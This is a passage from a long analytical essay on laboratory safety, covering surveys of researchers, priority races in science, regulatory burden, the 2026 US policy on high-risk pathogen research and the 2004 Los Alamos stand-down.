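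Junior and senior scientists also described their laboratories differently. About 40% of juniors said that people worked there alone every day, compared with 26% of seniors. Only 12% of juniors said safety took precedence over everything else, compared with 36% of seniors. Juniors may have answered differently because they saw more of what went on, not because they cared less about safety. More than half of them spent over 40 hours a week at the bench, compared with a fifth of seniors.

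When asked what hindered improvement, respondents most often chose "time and hassle" and apathy. Nearly a fifth said that safety rules had hurt their productivity. National law also seemed to affect how scientists assessed risk. Almost two-thirds of British scientists used their organisation's approved form to assess risks, which their regulator requires, but only a quarter of Americans did. More than half of the Americans assessed risk informally.

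### Does an involved PI prevent accidents?

Imke Schröder of the Center for Laboratory Safety and her colleagues later analysed the American responses by sector. Ménard and Trant give these figures from their analysis:

| | Academic | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |
| Assessed risk | 18% | 36% | 43% |

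Only 120 of these respondents worked in industry and 133 in government, compared with 991 in universities. The gaps between universities and industry are too large to be due to chance, but the three groups may have done different work, and industrial researchers may have been more reluctant to admit breaking a rule. Even in industry, fewer than half said they assessed risk.

Training was also patchy. About 70% of the academics had received safety training, but only 26% had received it within 30 days of starting experiments, and 35% had received extra training from their PI. Schröder also found that more than half of academic researchers underestimated their risk, according to *What Affects Researchers' Risk Perception in Academic Labs?* (Bechtold, 2018). Even people with secure jobs won't stop work they don't think is dangerous.

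In Schröder's best-known result, reported in UCLA's press release *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety*, 72% of junior academics whose PIs did not actively support safety had seen or suffered three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose PIs actively checked on safety. The direction of this difference is more believable than its size, because both numbers look too high. Only 30% of all survey respondents had witnessed even one major injury. The percentages may cover only people who had seen some injury, or "major" may have meant something different.

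Schröder said that the relationship was "not necessarily causal", and it could arise even if PIs prevented no injuries. People who have been hurt may be more willing to fill in a safety survey, and may blame their PI for the injury. Laboratories that do dangerous work could have more injuries whatever the PI does. Recruitment may also have skewed the sample, because some juniors received the survey from research leaders who had chosen to forward it and were probably more interested in safety than most.

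The survey was also cross-sectional. It questioned each person once, so it can't show whether a PI began checking before or after the injuries, some of which may have happened under a previous PI. To learn more, researchers would have to follow laboratories over several years and see whether injuries fell after PIs became involved, ideally choosing at random which PIs to train first.

Outsiders could do little to settle these questions at the time. According to the record for Nature Publishing Group's *Lab Safety 2012 Published Topline*, the Center and BioRAFT released summary figures but kept the raw data for their own analysis. Ménard and Trant complain more generally that researchers in this field rely on self-reports when they could observe behaviour directly, such as who wears goggles.

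### Is an injured student an employee?

American workplace safety law protects employees, but graduate students are not always employees. UCLA's chemical hygiene officer, Kolodziej (2025), explained on a mailing list for safety professionals that a student who is hurt while earning a wage for the work is an employee and can claim workers' compensation. The university may also have to record the injury for OSHA. A fellowship stipend doesn't count as a wage, and some students switch between wages and stipends.

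A student who wins a fellowship depends less on the PI's grant and so may feel freer to object to dangerous work, but can lose an employee's legal protection by accepting the fellowship.

Michele Dufault, an undergraduate working alone at Yale, died in 2011 after a lathe caught her hair. The Legal Examiner reported that OSHA found the lathe lacked guards and an emergency stop button, but did not fine Yale because Dufault was not an employee. Sangji was an employee, so the state could cite UCLA over her death. Federal OSHA coverage also depends on the employer. Wright, the United Steelworkers' safety director, pointed out that federal OSHA rules cover the University of Pittsburgh but not the local community college, whose staff work for the county.

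Universities can also change a student's employment status. Iowa State Daily's *Ambiguous employment status frustrates graduate students* (2022) described Kate Borchardt, who studied wild bees and developed a severe allergy after more than 17 stings. Iowa State had reclassified its graduate students from employees to students only, which complicated claims for workers' compensation.

Injured students have another reason to keep quiet when they don't know who will pay for their treatment. DCHAS's *Who pays when a graduate student gets hurt?* (2020) records a discussion among safety professionals and students about an injured student at Boston University. One participant had often seen students avoid treatment because they feared the bill. Another said that students drove each other to hospital to save more than $1,000 on an ambulance. A former department chair had seen universities treat graduate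 students as students or employees, whichever was convenient. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that some injuries go unreported for reasons unrelated to the PI.

Employee status would help students with the bills and bring more injuries into the official record. It wouldn't make students less dependent on the PI, though, and no one stopped Sangji's experiment even though she was an employee.

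### Students who inspect each other

Minnesota's student-run Joint Safety Team began in 2012 with help from the chemical company Dow. Each research group in the two departments has one or two safety officers, usually volunteers who serve for a year or two. Once a semester, officers from three or four laboratories visit each other's workplaces and score about a dozen items, such as waste labels and protective equipment, mostly from 1 to 5. An officer who gives a 4 or 5 must justify it with a description or a photograph. The team also runs an anonymous system for reporting near misses.

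This removes part of the fear of reporting, because the visiting student doesn't work for the laboratory's PI and can write down a problem that people there might hesitate to mention. Nobody gets punished, and the best laboratories win small prizes. However, the team can't make anyone fix anything. Miller (2019) says in *Impact of a pilot laboratory safety team* that such teams typically leave enforcement to others. At Minnesota, the university's professional inspectors require laboratories to fix the faults they find.

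During the first two years of visits, the share of items needing attention fell every semester, then levelled off. Adrahtas and colleagues blame the lack of further progress on turnover among the safety officers. From 2014 onwards, visitors almost always found more problems in the autumn than in the spring. One likely reason is that new people arrive over the summer, when the team is also less active. We would expect this pattern if labs lose safety habits when the people who have them leave.

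During the pandemic, officers had to score their own laboratories for two semesters. When visits by peers resumed in autumn 2021, the share of items with low scores doubled. Laboratories may have become worse in the meantime, but people also seem to notice fewer problems in their own workplace, or forgive more of them. Peers may be lenient as well. In the professional inspections, half of the items had failure rates above 20%, whereas in the autumn 2021 peer visits, only one item, the age of chemical waste, had low scores in more than 20% of laboratories. The two kinds of inspection used different criteria, which may explain some of the gap.

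Adrahtas and colleagues conclude that the team improved safety, but their evidence is limited. Team members wrote most of the study, changed the scoring several times, and had no comparison group or injury counts. They also claim that more people became willing to speak up, because willingness was more than one standard deviation above average in four semesters between 2017 and 2020. But three of the roughly twenty semesters would typically pass that mark by chance, and willingness dropped below average after the pandemic began. The early fall in faults is more encouraging than this result.

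### Are junior researchers passive?

Students and postdocs do much of the safety work in university laboratories. At the University of Minnesota, they inspect laboratories, train newcomers and answer colleagues' questions, and a member of one of the safety team's committees gets $200 a semester for this work. In the cancer laboratory that Evans and Silbey studied, postdocs decided who was ready to work with a dangerous virus.

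A student who can label waste without anyone's permission may still be unable to make a postdoc wait for safer equipment. Junior researchers also don't always want to stop; at Texas Tech, the students themselves chose to scale up.

A department chair could promise in writing to back student safety officers, as hospital administrators backed Peter Pronovost's nurses, and agree to hear disputes before the PI does. That would still require a chair willing to argue with a colleague on a student's behalf.

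## Does competition for priority make scientists accept more risk?

When a student halts an experiment, the laboratory may lose a week's work. If another group is after the same result, it could also lose the chance to publish first, and scientists give much of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. There is good evidence that this competition makes scientists' results worse, but very little on whether it makes their laboratories more dangerous.

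### Why scientists want to be first

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists have almost no property rights in their discoveries and keep only "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in them (quoted in Hill and Stein, 2025, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*). Recognition brings grants, promotion and prizes, and under the priority rule it goes mainly to whoever publishes first.

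The rule rewards speed because someone else is often close behind. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton claimed in 1961 that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", which several people would make independently. If he was right, a laboratory that waits a month may find that another has already published. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1968) wrote that James Watson's account of discovering the structure of DNA was above all the story of a race to beat a rival and win a Nobel Prize.

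The priority rule encourages scientists to work hard and publish what they find, but people have long complained about it. Charles Darwin disliked the custom of naming a species after the first person to describe it, because it put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose two laboratories are trying to make the same molecule. Each PI can have staff spend either ten hours a week or two on precautions such as hazard assessments and small trial batches.

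The winner gets 90 points of credit and the loser gets 10. If both laboratories work at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins four times out of five. A careful laboratory has a 2% chance of a serious accident during the project, and a hurried one has a 10% chance. If there is an accident, the PI loses 100 points in work and reputation, and other people, such as the injured student and the university, together lose another 100.

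Hurrying raises a laboratory's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, from 50% to 80% against a careful rival or from 20% to 50% against a hurried one. Winning is worth 80 points more than losing, so hurrying adds 24 points to the PI's average. The extra 8% chance of an accident subtracts only 8, so both PIs hurry. Each then averages 40 points, 50 from the race minus 10 for accidents. If both were careful, each would have the same chance of winning but would average 48 points, and the average harm to other people would be 2 points per laboratory instead of 10.

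| Change to the illustration | Points gained by hurrying | Points lost to extra accidents | What the PIs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 8 | Both hurry |
| The PI bears all the harm from an accident | 24 | 16 | Both hurry |
| The winner gets 71 points and the loser 29 | 12.6 | 8 | Both hurry |
| The winner gets 56 points and the loser 44 | 3.6 | 8 | Both take care |
| A rule makes both spend ten hours on precautions | not an option | not an option | Both take care |

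An enforced rule that binds both laboratories changes the result most, because it works however they split the credit and whoever bears the harm from accidents. Both PIs should welcome it, since each gains 8 points. If the rule binds only one laboratory, that laboratory's PI would average 24 points and the rival 64. A PI could therefore reasonably resist a university's own safety rule while supporting the same rule for everyone.

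Sharing the credit also removes the incentive to hurry if the winner gets less than about 63 points. Making the PI bear all the harm isn't enough by itself, because the PI's loss would have to triple, but it would be enough if the winner also got only 71 points.

In the table, the 56–44 split comes from real races and the 71–29 split from scientists' expectations. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams working on the same protein, or a very similar one, had finished before either published. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, so they had about 44% of the combined total. But the 822 scientists who answered their survey expected the loser to get 59% fewer, which would be about 29% of the total. In the illustration, PIs would take care if they knew the real split but hurry if they believed the scientists' estimate.

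Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34% fewer. Junior researchers may therefore have more reason to hurry than their PIs do.

The illustration leaves out any public benefit from getting a result sooner. It also assumes that precautions slow the work and that skipping them causes accidents.

### What racing does to the quality of results

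The best evidence that competition leads scientists to cut corners comes from structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and adjust a computer model until it fits the resulting pattern. A team in a hurry can settle for a poor crystal or a rough fit. Journals require authors to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that checks how well the model fits the data. These checks can be used to score how carefully a team worked, regardless of the protein's importance.

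Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They counted a project as a race if a second team had deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. Only about 7% of projects met this definition, and scientists may also hurry because of a rival who never appears. Hill and Stein therefore relied mainly on a protein's potential, which was their prediction of how often other papers would cite its structure. They based the prediction on facts known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

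Proteins with high potential were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those with low potential. Teams finished the structures of high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop that large would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

Quality might be lower for important proteins because they are harder to solve, but controlling for the size of the molecule made little difference. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that fill gaps in the database. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to race. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall equally for both kinds of team as potential rises.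 It fell for both, but by about 0.4 standard deviations more in ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein prefer this smaller figure as their estimate of competition's effect.

One of their results fits less well. Teams in actual races finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were practically as good. Hill and Stein attribute the similar quality to their rough measure of competition, but a rough measure would have weakened both comparisons, and the difference in time was still clear. Perhaps better teams end up in more races, which would hide a loss of quality.

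Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They randomly told some that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list of six. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers, although fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied.

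Scientists have tried versions of two remedies from the illustration. Structural biologists once had an informal rule that if a team had grown crystals of a protein, other teams would usually let them solve the structure. The rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. More recently, journals including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have promised not to penalise a paper because a rival published shortly before, which divides the credit more evenly.

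### Does the same hurry make laboratories less safe?

Hill and Stein measured the quality of results, not accidents or precautions, and none of the six checks in their survey concerned safety. Applying their findings to safety means assuming that hurried scientists drop precautions as readily as they drop extra experiments. That is more believable for slow precautions than for quick ones. Putting on goggles takes seconds, so a race gives little reason to skip them, but making an explosive in dozens of small batches can take weeks.

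Much of the rushed work that Hill and Stein timed was also done at a desk. They counted from the day a team X-rayed its crystal, so the period covers modelling and writing, which rarely injure anyone. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the structures again, whereas an injury often can't be undone. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

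Direct evidence on safety is scarce. Ménard and Trant searched for research on the causes of accidents in academic laboratories and found no studies of whether researchers' skills, experience or attitudes make a difference, or of circumstances such as working late at night. The only proper epidemiological study they found that covered several institutions examined 574 accidents in Colorado between 1966 and 1984. About four-fifths happened in teaching laboratories, where students usually repeat set experiments and aren't competing to make a discovery.

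Surveys show that researchers feel short of time, but people can be short of time without having a rival. "Time and hassle" was the most common obstacle to better safety in the 2012 survey of laboratory researchers, and it also came up in a small Canadian study that Ménard and Trant cite. The National Research Council quotes a graduate student's remark that "time is thesis", since students who produce more can graduate sooner. That student would have the same reason to hurry if no other laboratory were working on the topic.

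The accidents described earlier don't show whether competition makes scientists accept more risk either. Ménard and Trant list many factors that contributed to Sheri Sangji's death, but competition with another group isn't among them. The students at Texas Tech would have had the same practical reasons for making one large batch whether or not anyone else was studying the compound.

Nobody has shown whether laboratories competing for priority have more accidents than others. A university with several years of inspection records could start by checking whether a laboratory's violations rise when it works on a crowded topic. Chemistry would be a better field for this than structural biology, because more of the hurried work would involve dangerous materials.

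### Reasons to doubt that competition matters much

Competition can give a PI a selfish reason to be careful, because a fire may close a laboratory for months while its rival carries on. But this only motivates a PI who takes the danger seriously. In the illustration, a laboratory that hurried through ten projects would still have about a one in three chance of having no accident, and its members might conclude that hurrying was safe. Ménard and Trant cite a safety specialist who warns against this mistake of trusting a routine because nothing has gone wrong yet.

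A PI's reputation can also suffer, as Patrick Harran's did when the American Association for the Advancement of Science decided not to make him a fellow, but that followed a death and a prosecution. Ménard and Trant knew of no PI who had lost a job or funding over a poor safety record, despite proposals to consider safety in promotions and grants. Journals also help decide who gets credit, but in one study Ménard and Trant cite, only 8% of 726 chemistry journals required authors to mention safety.

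Tenured PIs did not have cleaner inspection records than untenured ones, although their jobs are more secure. This is only weak evidence against career pressure as a major cause of unsafe work, because tenured scientists still compete for grants and prizes, and a violation such as an untidy bench may have nothing to do with hurry.

Precautions may also take less time than scientists fear. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) compared laboratories at the University of California before and after stricter safety rules. The number of papers from laboratories that handled chemicals and biological materials did not change significantly relative to those that did only theory or computing. Laboratories that had often used dangerous compounds came to rely less on flammable materials and unfamiliar hazardous compounds, apparently without changing their overall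 research agenda. If these results are typical, most PIs would gain little by skipping precautions. However, even if a laboratory published as many papers as before, a delay of a week could still make it lose a close race.

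## Is oversight a needless burden or a threat to free inquiry?

A PI who has to spend an afternoon repeating last year's safety course may complain about oversight, and so may one who can't run an experiment for lack of permission to alter a virus. The first complaint is about lost time, so counting hours can help settle it. The second is about who decides what scientists may study and how, which a survey can't settle.

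### How much research time goes on safety?

The best-known US figures come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which federal agencies and research institutions try to cut the paperwork that comes with grants. Its first survey invited 23,325 faculty members with federal grants, and about 6,300 took part (Rockwell, 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*). The next survey, in 2012, drew answers from 13,453 PIs at 111 institutions, a response rate of 26%. These PIs spent an estimated 42% of their research time on federal projects meeting requirements instead of doing research, the same figure as in the first survey (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014, *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*). A later survey of more than 11,000 researchers again found a figure above 40% (Licitra, *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*, Association of American Universities).

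The figure is easy to misread because *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes it as time spent on "administrative and regulatory matters". In the 2012 survey, more than half of that time was spent writing. Proposals took about 15% of research time, and progress and final reports took about 7%. Schneider and colleagues concede that some of this writing may contribute to the research. The rest of that time, a fifth of research time, was spent buying equipment, watching budgets, managing staff, getting approvals and complying with every kind of regulation, including safety rules.

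The survey asked PIs which of 23 responsibilities they had dealt with in the past academic year, how much time each took from their research, and which frustrated them most. It did not measure the hours they spent on safety.

| Responsibility | PIs who dealt with it | Of those, share who said it took at least "some" time from research | Comments naming it as a top frustration (out of 6,105) |
|---|---|---|---|
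| Project finances | at least 80% | about 67% | over 1,300 |
| Research on human subjects | 44% | about 70% | over 800 |
| Research on animals | 25% | 79% | 630 |
| Biosafety | 34% | 43% | 58 |
| Chemical safety | 44% | 42% | 24 |
| Recombinant DNA | 22% | 37% | 19 |
| General laboratory safety, including inspections | 53% | 44% | 18 |
| Radiation safety | 21% | 43% | 13 |

The five laboratory safety rows add up to 132 comments, or about 2% of the total. This is probably an undercount, because the only search term listed for general laboratory safety was "lab safety", which could miss complaints about inspectors or goggles. Even five times as many comments would be well below the number for finances. The other columns suggest that safety work is a common but mostly mild nuisance. The 42% that someone might cite against laboratory inspections is mainly time spent applying for money and accounting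 for it.

However, the survey covered only PIs, many of whom hand safety work to students, postdocs and technicians. It is therefore much better evidence of how much time PIs themselves spend on safety work than of how much time the whole laboratory spends.

### Which complaints about burden are sound?

Some of the PIs' complaints are convincing. Several objected to "swipe tests", which check surfaces for radioactivity, in laboratories that had not used radioactive material for a long time. Others said they had to treat bacterial strains known to be safe as if they were dangerous, or register DNA work that had gone on for years without any sign of a hazard. Most of those who commented on biosafety thought that rules were essential but that the current ones did not serve their purpose.

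Such rules can also make laboratories less safe. The National Academies point out that compliance for low-risk work leaves researchers less time to attend to work that could hurt someone. Scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, made a related complaint in 2004, when their director stopped harmless work along with dangerous work.

The number of rules has grown. Of the federal research regulations and policies that agencies adopted or substantially changed since 1991, 62% date from 2014 to 2024. But the National Academies' main examples are about research security and data, not laboratory accidents. Universities with more than $100 million a year in federal research funds expected to spend an average of $444,008 a year on disclosing researchers' outside ties and funding, and nearly $1.4 million on NIH's policy for managing and sharing data. Universities that fear a violation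 often add to the burden by interpreting rules in the strictest possible way.

The 2025 study offers 53 options and three principles: making agencies' rules agree with each other, matching the strictness of a rule to the risk, and using software for more of the paperwork. It models the second principle on the review of research on people, where a study may be exempt, get a quick review or go before the full board. NIH's draft biosafety policy would do something similar for low-risk biological work.

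Reform has been slow. The National Academies recommended a Research Policy Board in 2016 to coordinate the rules, and Congress ordered the White House budget office to set one up within a year. According to the National Academies, the office never did, and the legal authority for the board expired in 2021. *Downsizing vs. Streamlining*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues in reply to the latest study that simplifying rules takes expert government staff with the power to do it. The study acknowledges that the federal workforce is shrinking.

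Matching rules to risk also requires someone to judge the risk, and the students at Texas Tech judged it badly. An exemption is safer when it depends on something another person can check, such as the quantity, the organism or the date the laboratory last used a radioactive source.

### What does freedom of inquiry protect?

The argument from freedom is that nobody knows in advance which research will prove important, and scientists who follow their own leads sometimes find important things that no official would have approved looking for. The argument extends to methods because a question is hard to separate from the means of answering it. A virologist barred from every experiment that would show how a virus spreads has little freedom to study the question.

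The legal scholar John Robertson defended free inquiry on constitutional grounds in "The Scientist's Right to Research" (1977), when Congress and several cities were debating recombinant DNA. He reasoned that if the First Amendment protects the publication of ideas, it must also protect the research that produces them. On his account, the government may not stop research because it dislikes what scientists might learn, but it may regulate their methods to protect people from injury. The US Supreme Court has never ruled that a right to research exists.

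The American Association of University Professors made a narrower case in a 2006 report on the boards that review research on people. It wanted to exempt studies that only survey or interview adults or observe public behavior. Academics understandably object to reviews of such studies, because restricting a method can rule out a topic. If a board tells a historian not to ask survivors of a massacre anything upsetting, the historian can't really study the massacre. But this argument depends on the method being nearly harmless, so it doesn't support exempting a chemist from a rule about explosives.

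Defenders of oversight usually reply that freedom to ask questions doesn't include freedom to put other people in danger. Newspapers have strong legal protection for what they print, but their printing plants still need fire exits. An adult who knowingly takes a risk alone has some claim to make that choice, but laboratory work rarely fits that description. A student may not understand the danger or feel able to refuse it, and nobody asks the people in the next building whether they accept it.

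I find this reply persuasive, with one reservation.

Almost any research carries some risk to someone, so an official who disliked a topic could nearly always find a safety reason to stop research on it. It therefore matters whether a rule controls the topic, the method or the publication of results.

Researchers can usually still study a question when a rule restricts their methods. UCLA's chemists could have studied the same reactions in lab coats, and a written limit of 100 milligrams at Texas Tech would not have stopped anyone from studying the explosive. Restricting topics is more serious because it can keep everyone from learning something, so it needs a stronger justification. A rule about methods also restricts the topic when the only method that can answer the question is the dangerous one.

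Controls on publication are meant to prevent a different danger, the misuse of results by readers. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. US government advisers first asked the journals to leave out details, then changed their minds, and both papers appeared in 2012. Withholding the papers would not have made a laboratory leak less likely, and a reader could still have tried to copy the published work however well the laboratories contained the virus.

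Part of what scientists defend as academic freedom is probably the wish of any skilled person to work without interference. In her interview with the Russell Sage Foundation, Susan Silbey said that experts who work with little supervision often see safety rules as obstacles and believe they know more than the regulators. She also named surgeons, financial analysts and executives as people whom organisations struggle to control. Most of them can't appeal to academic freedom, so their resistance probably has another source, which scientists may share.

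### The dispute over dangerous pathogen research

The hardest current case involves topics, methods and publication at once. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing NIH and other agencies to suspend funding for work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that the order led to the suspension of 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

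The permanent policy from the United States Government (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and officials released it eight days later. It bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example to public health, farming or the economy. The seven outcomes are:

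- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules)
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making an agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
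- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, such as the 1918 flu virus

Work that only "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes can still get funding, but a new national review body must first recommend whether the agency should fund it. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or with foreign institutions or individuals of concern.

PIs must assess their own proposals and certify their conclusions in writing. If an experiment produces an unexpected dangerous result, the PI must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A PI or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal summary, warns that a wrong certification could also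 lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

These provisions fix some weaknesses of ordinary biosafety committees. Institutional reviewers must have no conflict of interest, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which PIs declared no concern. The policy does not cover purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, so a scientist may design a dangerous virus on a computer but may not use federal money to make it. It regulates publication more lightly, through safeguards such as warning a journal before submitting a manuscript.

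The policy doesn't ban privately funded research. A university with federal life sciences funding must report such work every year, and the policy acknowledges that stopping it everywhere would take a new law. Legally, the government is declining to pay for the work rather than forbidding it, though the difference may be small for a biologist who depends on NIH.

### Objections and answers

Individual scientists criticised the policy soon after its release. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quoted Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to chill all infectious disease research. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function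 Policy* (2026), other experts said the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The scientific societies' response is harder to characterise. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a bulletin from a federation of biology societies, mainly explained that the government had replaced a short list of pathogens with a judgement about consequences.

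Lipsitch's point about vagueness is the strongest of these. Under the old system, a PI could look up the pathogen on a list. Now a laboratory that grows tuberculosis bacteria in low doses of a drug, to learn how resistance arises, plainly produces one of the seven outcomes. But the ban applies only if the result could seriously harm society, and critics note that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The document gives no number or worked example to distinguish a "substantial risk", which rules out funding, from a "non-trivial likelihood", which sends the project to review. It also defines a risk mitigation plan as something that does not allow "potential" dangerous research, yet requires such a plan before that research can get funding.

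Vague wording matters more when the penalties are severe. A PI who could lose five years of funding for misjudging a borderline experiment may drop one that is permitted, which would produce the chilling effect Gronvall describes whether or not anyone intended it.

Supporters see the broad wording as an advantage. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, argues that no list can cover everything biologists might create. He also welcomes the decision to make PIs responsible, since they know the work (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the ban as the first explicit prohibition of research that could endanger American lives.

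The two sides also disagree about the benefits. In August 2026 Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the Baltimore Sun that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, replied that they had conflated ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example of the dangerous kind helping to produce a test, drug or vaccine. This is a demanding standard for basic research, whose uses can take decades to appear. But an escaped pandemic virus could kill people who had no say in the experiment, so it seems fair to expect the people proposing the work to justify it. That argument is much weaker for research on a treatable disease that is already widespread.

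RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) proposes narrowing the disagreement by having agencies adopt objective, published criteria for what counts as dangerous. This would keep the focus on consequences while letting a PI work out before applying whether a project meets the criteria.

Much was still undecided in early October 2026. The national review body was due by 18 October. One passage of the policy gave agencies until 17 November to issue guidance, while another gave them until mid-January 2027. Universities also had until mid-January to set up their own review groups. NIH was keeping the suspended projects on hold until it had set its own requirements. Meanwhile, under the University of Michigan's *IBC Policies & Guidelines*, PIs were to keep answering a few questions on the usual proposal form and complete a longer self-assessment only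 if their answers called for one. If other universities do the same, most biologists will spend very little time on the new rules.

### A test for a proposed rule

Four questions help to separate a sound objection from an excuse:

1. If the work goes wrong, who gets hurt, and did they have a real choice about the risk?
2. Would following the rule change what people do in the laboratory, or only what they write down?
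3. Does the rule ask less of safer work, and can scientists tell beforehand which category theirs falls into?
4. Can scientists still pursue the question in another way? If they can't, the possible harm should be very large, and someone independent should make the decision and explain it.

Swipe tests fail the second and third questions when a laboratory gave up radioactive materials years ago and has already passed a final check. The PIs who complained about these tests were right, and dropping them would not reduce safety. A written limit on explosives at Texas Tech would have passed all four questions. It would have protected students who didn't understand the danger and made them ask before scaling up, without restricting smaller batches or stopping the research. Neither the burden nor a concern for free inquiry would have been a good reason to refuse it.

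The pathogen policy does well on the first question when the agent could start a pandemic, and its outside review body partly meets the fourth. It does badly on the third. The agencies could fix much of this by working through real cases in their guidance, starting with the suspended tuberculosis projects.

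## What happened when Los Alamos stopped all work in 2004?

In July 2004 G. Peter Nanos, a retired admiral who directed Los Alamos National Laboratory, ordered a stand-down, which is a suspension of work across an organisation while it reviews safety or security. The stand-down covered nearly everything from office administration to handling plutonium, and it took more than ten months for all activities to return to normal. The University of California ran the nuclear weapons laboratory under contract for the Department of Energy, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, oversaw it.

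A security problem and a safety accident led to the order. Two computer disks of classified information seemed to be missing, and a laser had injured a student. Nanos blamed both on people who ignored the rules, but he had much better evidence for this for the laser injury.

### The disks and the laser

Staff reported the disks missing on 7 July, according to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The laboratory had lost track of ten other classified disks in late 2003. The university stopped only some computer operations that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*.

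The laser accident happened on 14 July. An undergraduate was helping a PI study particles of simulated soil in a sealed chamber. One laser threw the particles up, and a second was meant to analyse them. To see the particles better, the PI lit them with the second laser's flash lamps, which he believed he could do without the laser itself firing. He removed the block that stopped the beam behind the chamber, looked in and told the student to look too. Neither wore eye protection. The laser fired and burned a hole in her left retina, and she permanently lost central vision in that eye.

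*LANL Investigation of a Laser Eye Injury* (Tarantino, Derkacs and colleagues) describes problems that would be familiar in a university. The PI had set up the new experiment the day before the injury, and the laboratory's hazard plan did not cover it. He had worked at Los Alamos for 23 years and won several awards, and his managers inferred from his reputation and lack of accidents that he worked safely. His team leader had not been in the room for about nine months. The student knew from her training that she needed eye protection, but wore it less as she picked up the PI's habits. A co-worker had repeatedly reminded him to wear it, but never told a manager that he wasn't wearing it.

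The response to the accident was also poor. The PI took the student to the medical office about half an hour later. Both said the laser had been off, so the examiner discounted a laser injury. The PI tried to reach his group leader that evening and told him the next morning, but senior managers did not hear until about 5:30 that afternoon. After the accident, the PI also asked the student to sign and backdate the work document.

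### "Cowboys"

On 15 July Nanos stopped all work with classified disks and other removable storage. The next day he extended the order to all work at the laboratory except activities designated as critical.

Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) reported that the laboratory's director told employees the University of California would lose the laboratory if any "cowboys" who thought themselves exempt from the rules did something stupid. At a staff meeting he invited anyone who found the rules silly to resign, and added, "If I have to restart the Laboratory with 10 people, I will." He had some reason to fear for the laboratory, since members of Congress were openly angry about its security and the Department of Energy was about to open the university's contract to other bidders for the first time.

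Los Alamos suspended 23 people, 19 over the disks and four over the laser accident. Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) reported that by November the lab had fired four people and punished eight others, and that a laser physicist was preparing to appeal his dismissal. Some staff responded with a bumper sticker that read "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone". The Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (2004) reported that managers took it as more proof that scientists treated the rules as a joke.

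### How the laboratory restarted

The restart was more selective than the stop. Managers from the laboratory and NNSA sorted 384 activities by risk:

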